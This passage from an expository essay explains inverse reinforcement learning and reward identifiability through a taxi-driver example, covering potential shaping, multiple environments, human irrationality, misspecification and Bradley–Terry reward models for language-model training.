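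Krishnamurthy contrasts this with Ng and Russell's approach, which assumes that the agent is optimal instead of first testing this with Afriat's theorem. His observer also probes the agent, while theirs only watches it. Krishnamurthy describes how the radar could make its utility harder to infer by giving up a little performance and choosing responses that barely satisfy Afriat's inequalities.

Potential shaping does not arise in this approach, because each response is a separate choice from a known budget and does not affect the next one. For the same reason, the method cannot by itself divide the value of a long series of actions into rewards for each step, as the taxi driver's observer wanted to do. Its advantage is that the observer sees the radar choose at many different prices, while the taxi driver's observer has seen her in only one environment.

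## What observing the agent in several environments adds

Suppose the authorities close the taxi driver's road from s₁ to s₂ but leave the road back open. She can still set off for s₂, but she loses the hour and ends up back in s₁. The reward for each action in each district is the same as before, and her discount factor is still 0.9. The table compares her original reward with the shaped one, which fitted her behaviour perfectly while the road was open. The Q values assume she acts optimally afterwards.

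| Action | Original reward | Q value, road closed | Shaped reward | Q value, road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in s₁ | 1 | 10 | 1 | 82 |
| Try to move to s₂ | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| Stay in s₂ | 2 | 20 | 1 | 64.9 |
| Move back to s₁ | 0 | 9 | −10 | 71 |

Under the original reward, she should now stay wherever she is. Under the shaped reward, she should spend every hour trying to get through, because each attempt gives her 9. If she is in s₂, she should even accept a loss of 10 to get back to s₁ and start trying. A robot taxi trained on the shaped reward would do the same. It would earn nothing under the driver's real reward, although it could have earned 10 from s₁ or 20 from s₂.

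When the authorities only removed an action, the observer could still predict her behaviour, because the remaining actions led to the same places as before. Here the action is still available but leads somewhere else, so the potentials no longer cancel.

For the same reason, the observer can reject the shaped reward when the road is closed. If the driver makes no errors, seeing her stay in s₁ for one hour rules it out. A softmax driver stays there 73.1% of the time under the original reward and 0.03% of the time under the shaped one, so one hour of staying is about 2,200 times as likely under the original.

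Observing the driver for more hours in s₁ rules out almost every other candidate too. Both actions there now lead back to s₁, so future rewards cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio between her two percentages is the difference between the two immediate rewards, which is 1. Shaping the original reward with potentials φ₁ and φ₂ would change that difference to 1 + 0.9(φ₁ − φ₂), so the potentials must be equal. Equal potentials of c only lower every reward by 0.1c. The observer therefore knows the reward up to an added constant, and can tell that the driver would rather start in s₂, which her behaviour on the open road did not reveal, but still cannot tell whether she enjoys an hour in s₁ or just dislikes it less than the trip.

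### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general version of this result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They consider two softmax agents who have the same reward but face different transition rules, have different discount factors, or both. Write E for the average over next states in one environment and Ẽ for the average in the other, with discount factors γ and γ̃. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equations

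w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

can hold only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. If so, either no single reward explains both agents' behaviour, or the observer can identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if the observer can shape the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same new reward both times.

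The condition is hard to check in this form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent calculation. For each action, take the table T of transition probabilities in each environment, write the two matrices I − γT side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others. For the taxi driver, the matrix is:

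| | s₁, road open | s₂, road open | s₁, road closed | s₂, road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in s₁ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Move from s₁ | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay in s₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Move from s₂ | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The last row is ten times the third minus nine times the first, and the other three are independent, so the rank is 3, as required. If the road had been open both times, the rank would have been 2. Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair met the condition.

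Two drivers on the same roads can also be enough if one is less patient. With a discount factor of 0.4, a driver who makes no errors and has the original reward would stay in s₁ even with the road open, because staying is worth 1.67 and moving is worth 1.33, whereas with the shaped reward she would still move.

Environments that differ only slightly can satisfy the rank condition but still be of little practical use. Suppose that, instead of a closure, roadworks turn back one attempt in a hundred. The rank is still 3, but to work out how much more valuable s₂ is than s₁, the observer has to divide a combination of log percentages by 0.009 instead of 0.9, so errors in those percentages matter at least a hundred times as much. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity, and Rolland and colleagues calculate how far a matrix estimated from data must be from failing the condition before an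 observer can trust it.

For some agents, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is the case when part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else. For example, if the driver's situation includes the weather, which she cannot influence, then adding a bonus to her reward for every sunny hour changes none of her choices, whatever the roads or the climate. The ambiguity may be harmless as long as she cannot affect the weather she gets, but it would matter if someone offered her a job in a sunnier city.

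An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without knowing the reward. Every reward that fits the observed environments predicts the right behaviour in the new one if and only if watching the agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. Watching the agent with the road open does not meet this condition for predicting what it does with the road closed. The condition did hold in a 400-state model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Observing the firm at two levels of volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, far short of the required 799, but this was enough to predict its investment at a much higher level of volatility.

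### Environments chosen by an experimenter

An agent that never errs reveals less in each environment than a softmax agent does, so the observer needs more environments and has to choose them well.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an experimenter who can set any transition rule and an agent whose reward depends only on its state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state forever or switch to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. A binary search over α shows where each state's reward lies between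 those of the worst and best states.

The search can cover all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the accuracy required. For 100 states and an error of at most 1% of the range, about 20 environments are enough. The experimenter still cannot determine the reward's unit or zero point, but Amin and Singh argue that these are only matters of representation, because changing them alters no choice in any environment.

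Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. If an agent always heads for square x, the observer cannot tell whether it also values square y, which lies on the way. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y and roughly how much. They simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and estimation method they tried gave an estimated reward that was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

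Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the environment fixed and vary a known reward instead. A person has an unknown reward, such as a concern for safety or courtesy, that stays the same in every task, and each task adds a known reward to it. In each state, the person can stay or leave for a reference state. If she stays when the task adds a penalty of 0.3 for staying but leaves when it adds 0.4, the state is worth between 0.3 and 0.4 more to her than the reference state. Because the experimenter knows the size of the penalty, only an additive constant in her reward remains undetermined.

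If the experimenter does not choose the tasks, identification may fail, but a machine acting for the person can still learn to make few mistakes. It keeps a region of rewards that fit her corrections so far and acts on the reward at the centre. It makes a mistake when its plan is worse than hers by more than ε. She then demonstrates what she would have done, which rules out the rewards on one side of a cut through the centre. By Amin and colleagues' bound, a machine facing ten unknown weights, with ε set to 0.01, makes at most about 1,570 mistakes, however many tasks follow. If every task is the same, the machine may never learn the reward, but it can copy her first demonstration and make no more mistakes.

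### How far the comparison with prices goes

Changing the roads helps the driver's observer in the same way that changing prices helps the shopper's. But two road networks reveal the driver's whole reward up to a constant, whereas the chain theorem needs prices that become dense, and no finite number of purchases reveals every strict preference. The difference comes from the observer's assumptions. The driver's reward consists of four numbers, while a preference ranks infinitely many baskets, and the softmax formula converts her percentages into exact differences in value. Without that formula, near ties are a problem again, and Amin and Singh's experimenter only gets within ε of the reward.

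Prices also change on their own, though often not by much. Roads rarely change, and two people with different discount factors seldom have identical rewards. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent as its environment changes over time, which happens constantly in finance.

Learning from several environments requires the agent's reward to stay the same across them. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting, that people's decision rules change when policy does. Economists get round this by recovering people's rewards, as in the Danish car-tax study that Rawat and Rust describe, but the method fails if the new policy changes what people want as well as what they can do.

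An observer can partly test the assumption, because the taxi driver's behaviour on the two road networks gives four independent percentages, while her reward contains only three numbers apart from the constant. From her behaviour with the road open and her choices in s₁ after the closure, the observer can calculate how often she should now leave s₂. She should leave 0.03% of the time, down from 3.4%, because she could never return. If she leaves much more often than that, no fixed reward explains her behaviour on both networks.

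The test cannot detect every failure, because it depends on an attempt to reach s₂ earning the same reward whether or not she gets there. If she instead received her shaped reward of 9 for arriving and nothing for a failed attempt, she would stay in s₁ after the closure, as a driver with the original reward would. As Cao and colleagues note, Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that when shaping uses the state the agent actually reaches, it leaves the best policies unchanged under every transition rule. If rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, no change to the roads will distinguish the two drivers, though a change in the discount factor still could.

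### Structure in place of variety

An observer with only one environment can sometimes make up for it by assuming more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues note that if the reward depends only on the state, observing one softmax agent is enough whenever the actions' transition tables differ sufficiently, as they do for the taxi driver. The observer could also tell from her percentages that this assumption is false, since no reward that depends only on the state fits them.

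Knowing which features the reward depends on also helps to identify it. For the simulated firm, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. Two environments were then enough to identify the three weights exactly, with no undetermined constant, although they had not been enough to identify an unrestricted reward.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment if the reward does not change over time. Suppose the taxi driver's shift is about to end, nothing afterwards depends on where she is, and she makes no errors. With three hours left she moves from s₁ to s₂, but with one or two left she stays, because she would not have time to make up for what she loses on the trip. Under the shaped reward she would move even in the last hour. Cao and colleagues prove that a softmax agent's behaviour before a deadline identifies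 a reward function that does not change over time, up to an additive constant, if the final reward is known, the agent can reach every state, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward change over time but look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline and extends each period for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour in it. They prove that no explanation has fewer changes, but the one they find may still be false, because an agent's tastes may change more often than is needed to explain its behaviour.

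They also search for rewards built from as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. In simulations on a five-by-five grid, a reward found this way also worked well after they blocked some passages. Its policy gave new demonstrations an average log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a standard method that assumes a fixed reward. This is encouraging, but the true reward in the simulation really did have only two features.

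### What the sample-size results measure

All these identification theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, but estimating it can take a lot of data. When Shehab and colleagues gave their algorithm the exact policy, it found all five changes in a simulated agent's reward. With 200,000 demonstrations it found about one change on average, and it needed eight million to find all five at the right times. Amin and Singh's logarithmic bound is on the number of environments and assumes that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state of each one, so it doesn't include the demonstrations needed to estimate the policy.

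Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in a reward's weights shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also show that, with deterministic transitions and a reward of the assumed form, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. But in their measure, an error in the weights counts for more if it affects behaviour more in the observed environment. If the driver rarely meets a toll road, her observer may be badly wrong about how much she dislikes tolls and still have a small error by this measure. That mistake could matter much more in a city full of toll roads.

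Other researchers estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour. They usually measure success by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated set and the true one. For the taxi driver on the open road, the true set contains both the original reward and the shaped one. An observer could therefore estimate the set almost perfectly, pick the shaped reward from it and send a robot taxi to the closed road.

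*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) measures how much worse someone does by relying on a wrong reward. In its games, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower with an unknown reward gives a softmax response. For example, rangers choose patrols and a poacher chooses where to hunt. Suppose the rangers always split their time equally between north and south. One poacher gets 2 from hunting in the north when it is unguarded and nothing when it is guarded, while another gets 1 either way. Both expect 1 from the north, so if they value the south equally, they respond identically to this patrol. But if the rangers start guarding only the north, the first poacher has much more reason to leave the north.

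Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who learns only from the follower's responses to one fixed strategy cannot be sure of getting close to the best result, even with unlimited observations. If the leader varies its strategy to learn about the follower, its shortfall can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. The guarantee does not extend to learning the follower's reward, which may remain uncertain wherever it doesn't affect the leader's best strategy.

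## When the agent makes mistakes of an unknown kind

To infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, an observer needs to know how those preferences lead to behaviour. The results so far apply to agents that always choose the best option, or that err at random but usually favour the better one. People also make systematic mistakes. If an observer does not know what kind of mistakes someone makes, any behaviour could reflect either a preference or an error.

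### How far people are from maximising

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. With each budget, a person divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be the one. The prices of points in the two accounts changed from budget to budget. At the end, the computer picked one budget at random and paid the person €0.25 for every point in its winning account.

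Choices either satisfy GARP or violate it, so Choi and colleagues measured how close people came to satisfying it. They used Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, which weakens the definition of revealed preference. At efficiency level e, between 0 and 1, basket x is directly revealed preferred to y only if y cost no more than e times what the person spent on x. Lowering e removes some of these revealed preferences, and the index is the highest e at which no violations remain. Osborne and Rubinstein's consumer, who spends her 2 coins on whichever good costs more, could have bought the basket she rejected for 1 coin each time, so her index is 0.5.

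The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the violations. In an earlier experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

With a 12% allowance for error, the chain theorem would fail. Suppose an observer of the shopper who maximises x₁x₂ accepts a link only if the next basket cost at most 88.1% of her budget. Because she spends half her budget on each good, her utility falls by at least 22% with every such link. She values A at 16 and D at 12. Two or more links from A lead to baskets worth at most 9.6 to her, and no single link reaches D. The observer therefore could not confirm that she prefers A to D, however many purchases she made.

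The index also understates some mistakes. Suppose a shopper buys x when y costs half as much, and later buys y when x costs 1% less. Removing either link breaks the cycle, and the index counts only the smaller adjustment, so she scores 0.99. If the first purchase was the mistake, she spent twice as much as she needed to.

Consistent mistakes do not lower the index. Someone who puts every point into the same account scores 1, even though that account is often the more expensive one. She might take 50 points in one account when she could have had 100 in the other, which was equally likely to pay out. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. A person who cares only about her chances of winning each amount should remain consistent in the combined data, but the average score fell to 0.733.

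The index also doesn't show why someone is inconsistent. She may have misclicked, used a rule of thumb, or judged her options against a reference point that changed from round to round. Choi and colleagues add that some people may score well only because they follow a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, in which case the ranking their choices reveal may not be their own.

They also found that people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after adjusting for factors such as income and education. This suggests the score reflects an ability people use outside the laboratory. But Chen and colleagues found that Chinese shoppers' consistency in an experiment need not carry over to the supermarket.

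### Many planners and rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) separate an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner maps the reward function to behaviour and contains all the agent's errors and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows it perfectly, so further observation in the same environment cannot help.

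Any reward function then fits any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

The taxi driver moves from s₁ to s₂ and stays there. At least four explanations fit her behaviour. Robot taxis that maximised the rewards inferred from different explanations would act differently, or act the same way for different reasons.

| Her planner | Her reward | What the robot would do |
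|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best plan | 1 for staying in s₁, 2 for staying in s₂, 0 for moving | Go to s₂ and stay |
| Chooses the worst plan | −1 for staying in s₁, −2 for staying in s₂, 0 for moving | Drive back and forth forever |
| Follows a habit, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Looks only at the next hour | 1 for moving to s₂ or staying there, 0 otherwise | Go to s₂ and stay |

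The driver who chooses the worst plan by her own reward is the most troubling. Her reward is the reverse of the original, so the two reversals cancel, leaving the same behaviour. If the robot maximised her reward, it would earn nothing under the original reward, which is the worst possible result.

Potential shaping also left the reward ambiguous, but the observer could resolve that by watching the driver on different roads. That does not help here. If the authorities closed the road to s₂, for instance, a driver who chose the worst plan under the reversed reward would still do the same as the original driver.

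A robot cannot protect itself by acting cautiously either. From s₁, the best plan is worth 18 under the original reward and the worst is worth 0. If a robot's plan is worth v under the original reward, it loses 18 − v compared with the best plan if that reward is right, and v if the reversed one is. These losses add up to 18, so at least one is 9 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues, in which any policy the robot follows has, under some reward function, a loss at least half as large as the greatest loss any policy could have under any reward function.

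### Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Given the simplest planner and reward that together fit the driver's behaviour, a short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward to produce her policy. A little more code can turn that policy into a habit and pair it with a reward of zero, so the habit explanation is only slightly longer than the simplest explanation of any kind. The perverse explanation is only slightly longer than the true one, because it puts a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward.

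The argument depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. They assume a reasonable language, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take little code.

Even with such a language, small differences in length could matter. If each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability, an explanation that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But this does not reliably count against the perverse driver. A program that searches for the worst plan need not be longer than one that searches for the best, and a table of rewards is about as long with its signs reversed. If one explanation is slightly shorter, that may be because of the language rather than the driver.

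If someone's behaviour comes from a few goals and a compact method of planning, the shortest program for her behaviour might be the true planner applied to the true reward. The habit explanation would need the same program and a little extra code, so Occam's razor would favour the true explanation, but by only a few bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for people the true explanation is much more complex than this. They argue that a reasonable account of someone's biases must match human judgements about what counts as a mistake, and that her behaviour does not contain all of those judgements. They note that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about lotteries. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

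This shows that people have no agreed method of separating mistakes from goals. It is weaker evidence about how much code an accurate separation would need, since people may disagree about something that has a short description. The conjecture is plausible but unproved. Even without it, simplicity gives the observer no dependable reason to prefer the true explanation to the perverse one.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the habit explanation remains among the simplest even if slow programs also count as complex. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the habit explanation, but would still allow one that treats the agent as following habit in half of the situations and considering only the next hour in the other half.

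They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they fall short of getting it. People often agree when they infer what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The practical question is which ones an observer can justify.

### Assuming a particular kind of noise

The usual solution is to assume the softmax formula, under which the agent chooses better actions more often. This excludes the perverse driver only by assumption. When Chambers and colleagues allowed for random errors in subjects' choices, they needed a similar but weaker assumption, that the subject picks the better of two options more than half the time.

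The softmax formula is compatible with an agent that makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute the randomness to things the observer cannot see. For example, the taxi driver may sometimes stay in s₁ because a friend is visiting. On this view, every choice she makes is right for her, but a robot designer who treats the same choice as a mistake would want the robot to avoid it.

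Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions about an agent still let an observer infer a usable reward. They test whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies the same way. If the observer assumes that the agent never errs, any misspecification can make the inferred reward fail even the easier test.

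The softmax assumption is safer, but it has two versions. In the first, which describes the taxi driver, the agent evaluates each action by allowing for the noise in its own later choices. In the second, known as Boltzmann rationality, the agent evaluates each action as if it will act perfectly afterwards. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer the right best policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact percentages. With either version, however, the observer can rank all policies correctly only if the formula is right in every respect except the amount of noise.

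None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition rule, so an agent with false beliefs about the results of its actions could mislead the observer.

### How much a small error can cost

A failure to rank every policy correctly might be minor, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the inferred reward can be. On its scale, two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

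They prove that for softmax agents, and any other agent whose policy varies continuously with its reward, even a tiny error in the policy can lead an observer to infer a reward whose distance from the true one is arbitrarily close to 1. A driver who hardly cares where she works chooses each action about half the time, so a tiny change in her percentages can turn a slight preference for s₂ into a slight preference for s₁. Because this distance ignores how strong preferences are, it treats the two rewards as opposites. The risk of such an error may be much lower when the driver has strong preferences.

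They also prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can be at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which they describe as very large. In the taxi example, the driver's discount factor is 0.9, but suppose the observer assumes 0.89. As before, the observer can pick any value for each district and find a reward that reproduces her percentages exactly. But if a robot then plans with that reward and the correct factor, the potentials no longer cancel completely. The robot gets a false bonus for arriving in a district, equal to 0.01 times the value the observer picked for it. If the observer picked 1,000 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, the robot gets a bonus of 10 for each hour that ends in s₁, so it will go there and stay.

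However, that reward is absurd, because it assigns about 1,000 to a trip to s₂ and −893 to the trip back. An observer who instead correctly assumes that trips have zero reward recovers rewards of 0.99 and 2.01 for staying in the two districts, where the true values are 1 and 2. Even with an assumed discount factor of 0.5, the recovered rewards are 0.60 and 2.40, and the robot still goes to the correct district.

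The theorem therefore shows that an observer who considers every possible reward has no guarantee against a large error, though not that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but the observer must then be sure that the set still contains the true reward.

### When people discount the future inconsistently

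The assumption that each further hour of delay reduces a reward's worth by the same proportion is doubtful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a standard example. Most people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 some of them take the $100 rather than wait another day for $110. No fixed discount factor explains both choices. If a day's delay multiplies a reward's worth by more than about 0.91, they should wait both times, and if by less, they should wait neither time.

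Hyperbolic discounting explains the reversal by dividing a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 0.2 a day, $110 tomorrow is worth about $92 today, so the person prefers $100 today. From 30 days away, the $110 is worth about $15.30 and the $100 about $14.30, so the person plans to wait.

A similar pattern could keep the taxi driver in s₁. Suppose that, besides the usual discounting, she counts everything after the present hour at half its worth. Moving now is worth 9 to her, while staying for one more hour and then moving is worth 9.1. She therefore stays, intending to leave in an hour. An hour later she faces the same choice and stays again, so she never leaves. If she foresaw this, she would compare the 9 from moving now with the 5.5 from staying forever, and move immediately.

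An observer who assumed ordinary discounting, free trips and no mistakes would conclude that she likes an hour in s₁ at least 90% as much as an hour in s₂, when in fact she likes it half as much. A robot that relied on this conclusion might keep her in s₁, even though she plans to leave whenever she plans ahead.

Shah and colleagues show that assuming the wrong bias can be just as harmful. Someone starts a paper a month early, works through several nights and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated how long it would take. But an observer who attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

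In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate left open whether their result about wrong discount factors has a counterpart for hyperbolic discounting.

### Learning the mistakes from tasks with known goals

An observer who knows what someone wants in some tasks can study how she pursues it and use what they learn to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in simulations. Their demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and some discounted hyperbolically. The researchers simulated each type with and without softmax noise.

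Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each demonstrator's planning, using 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids, and measured how much reward an ideal planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards.

| How the observer models the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
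| Learned together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be softmax | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With no known rewards and no assumption that the demonstrator was competent, the network learned almost nothing useful about the rewards. Yet it predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of a perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 62.0% for the network that had learned from known rewards. An observer can therefore predict behaviour well in new surroundings without having found the right reward.

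The gains from learning the bias varied. The methods in the table all used a neural network that plans only approximately, but Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator. For the six demonstrators without noise, the exact planner beat the learned model every time, earning between 87.5% and 98.9%. With noise it did much worse, earning less than 9% for two of the six. Systematic biases did little harm in these grids as long as the demonstrator still ended up on the best square, but that may not hold for more complicated tasks.

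This approach also assumes that people plan the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem.

People's goals are also hard to know. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people partly for this reason. If real people were asked to supply both their behaviour and their rewards, experimenters would already need to know which biases affected the answers. Paying people makes their goals easier to guess, but they may also want to finish quickly or please the experimenter.

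### Evidence from inside the mind

We might be able to separate the planner from the reward by examining the process that produces the behaviour, even if observing the behaviour alone is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it, but her opponent has been betting confidently. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and let him win.

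She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is likely to. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win a large sum, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two possible rewards are exact opposites in this round, yet both lead her to call.

An observer who could read the player's thoughts could tell what she wants without seeing another hand. She wants the money if she calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, but she wants her opponent to win if she studies his manner and calls when she expects to lose.

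To do this, the observer has to know what the parts of her reasoning stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote the two versions as short computer programs with labels, such as one for the probability of winning. A brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to work out which activity represents that probability. This looks like an empirical problem that science could make progress on, unlike extracting the answer from behaviour alone. But the observer would still need to decide which parts of her thinking count as goals and which as errors.

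Watching her in other games might also settle the matter in practice. If she knew her opponent's cards and still tried to lose, most people would conclude that she wanted him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this conclusion already relies on assumptions about how people pursue their goals.

### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect choices

Mistakes can hide what an agent wants, but Chan and colleagues show that they can also reveal it if the observer knows what kind of mistakes the agent makes.

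In one of their simulations, a car has to merge into traffic, and the observer wants to know which of four possible values its driver places on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whichever value is correct, so the observer learns almost nothing. The behaviour of a driver who plans only three or five steps ahead depends more on what she wants. She also merges if she cares little about speed, but she swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot.

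The taxi driver's softmax noise likewise revealed how strong her preferences were. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases softmax behaviour identifies the reward exactly, while perfect behaviour reveals nothing about it.

They also simulated nine kinds of agent, eight of them irrational, in small random environments with 64 possible rewards each. For every type of irrationality except exaggerated sensitivity to losses, at least one degree of it gave the observer better results than perfect rationality did.

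These gains can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased agents as softmax agents, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. Shah and colleagues' observer still earned nearly 80% of the maximum under the same assumption, but their measure counted only what someone could earn by relying on the inferred reward, which may be a lot even if most of its details are wrong. Chan and colleagues penalised the observer for being confident in a wrong reward.

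More encouragingly, an observer who knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength often still did much better than one who assumed softmax noise. This held even for some agents with the wrong discount factor, which seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem. The results differ because Chan and colleagues' observer considered only a short list of rewards, which excluded the huge potentials that turned a small error about the taxi driver's discount factor into a large one.

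### Learning from people's comparisons of answers

Companies that train language models face the same problem when they ask people to compare two answers to a prompt. A computer gives each answer a score that fits the raters' choices, and the company then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. The usual way to calculate the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers x and y have scores s(x) and s(y), the probability that a rater prefers x is

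1 / (1 + exp(s(y) − s(x))).

This is the softmax formula for two options. If two answers' scores differ by 1, it predicts that raters will choose the higher-scored answer 73.1% of the time. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of them. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another, just as the taxi driver's choices could not show where she would rather start.

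If raters choose x over y three times as often as y over x, and y over z three times as often as z over y, the model predicts that they will choose x over z nine times as often as z over x. Trainers can test this prediction, which Chambers and colleagues' estimator does not make.

Both methods were designed to recover a single preference, but raters may differ in what they prefer. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The model scores the short answer 0.41 higher, just as it would if every rater slightly preferred it but chose the long one by mistake 40% of the time. Here nobody made a mistake, and the minority may care far more about getting the long answer than the majority does about getting the short one.

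With three answers, disagreement can even reverse a majority's ranking. Suppose 55% of raters rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a rambling one third. The other 45% rank the detailed answer first, the rambling one second and the short one third. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against detailed | Wins against rambling | Total |
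|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 110% |
| Detailed | 45% | – | 100% | 145% |
| Rambling | 45% | 0% | – | 45% |

The best-fitting scores must predict the right total number of wins for each answer, so the detailed answer gets the highest score. The model predicts that it will beat the short answer 63% of the time, although it wins only 45%. If trainers removed the rambling answer, the short answer would score higher than the detailed one. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers trainers include, and collecting more ratings would not change this. Chambers and colleagues' estimator would put the short answer first because that ranking contradicts the fewest choices, but the ranking would reflect the majority's preference, not one that all the raters share.

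Here the trainers could see that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit. They would have no such warning if most raters lacked the knowledge to judge an answer. Suppose one answer is correct and the other is wrong but sounds confident. If 30% of raters spot the error and choose the correct answer, while the rest choose the wrong one 80% of the time, the correct answer is chosen in only 44% of comparisons. The wrong answer then gets the higher score, and collecting more ratings makes that score more precise without correcting the error.

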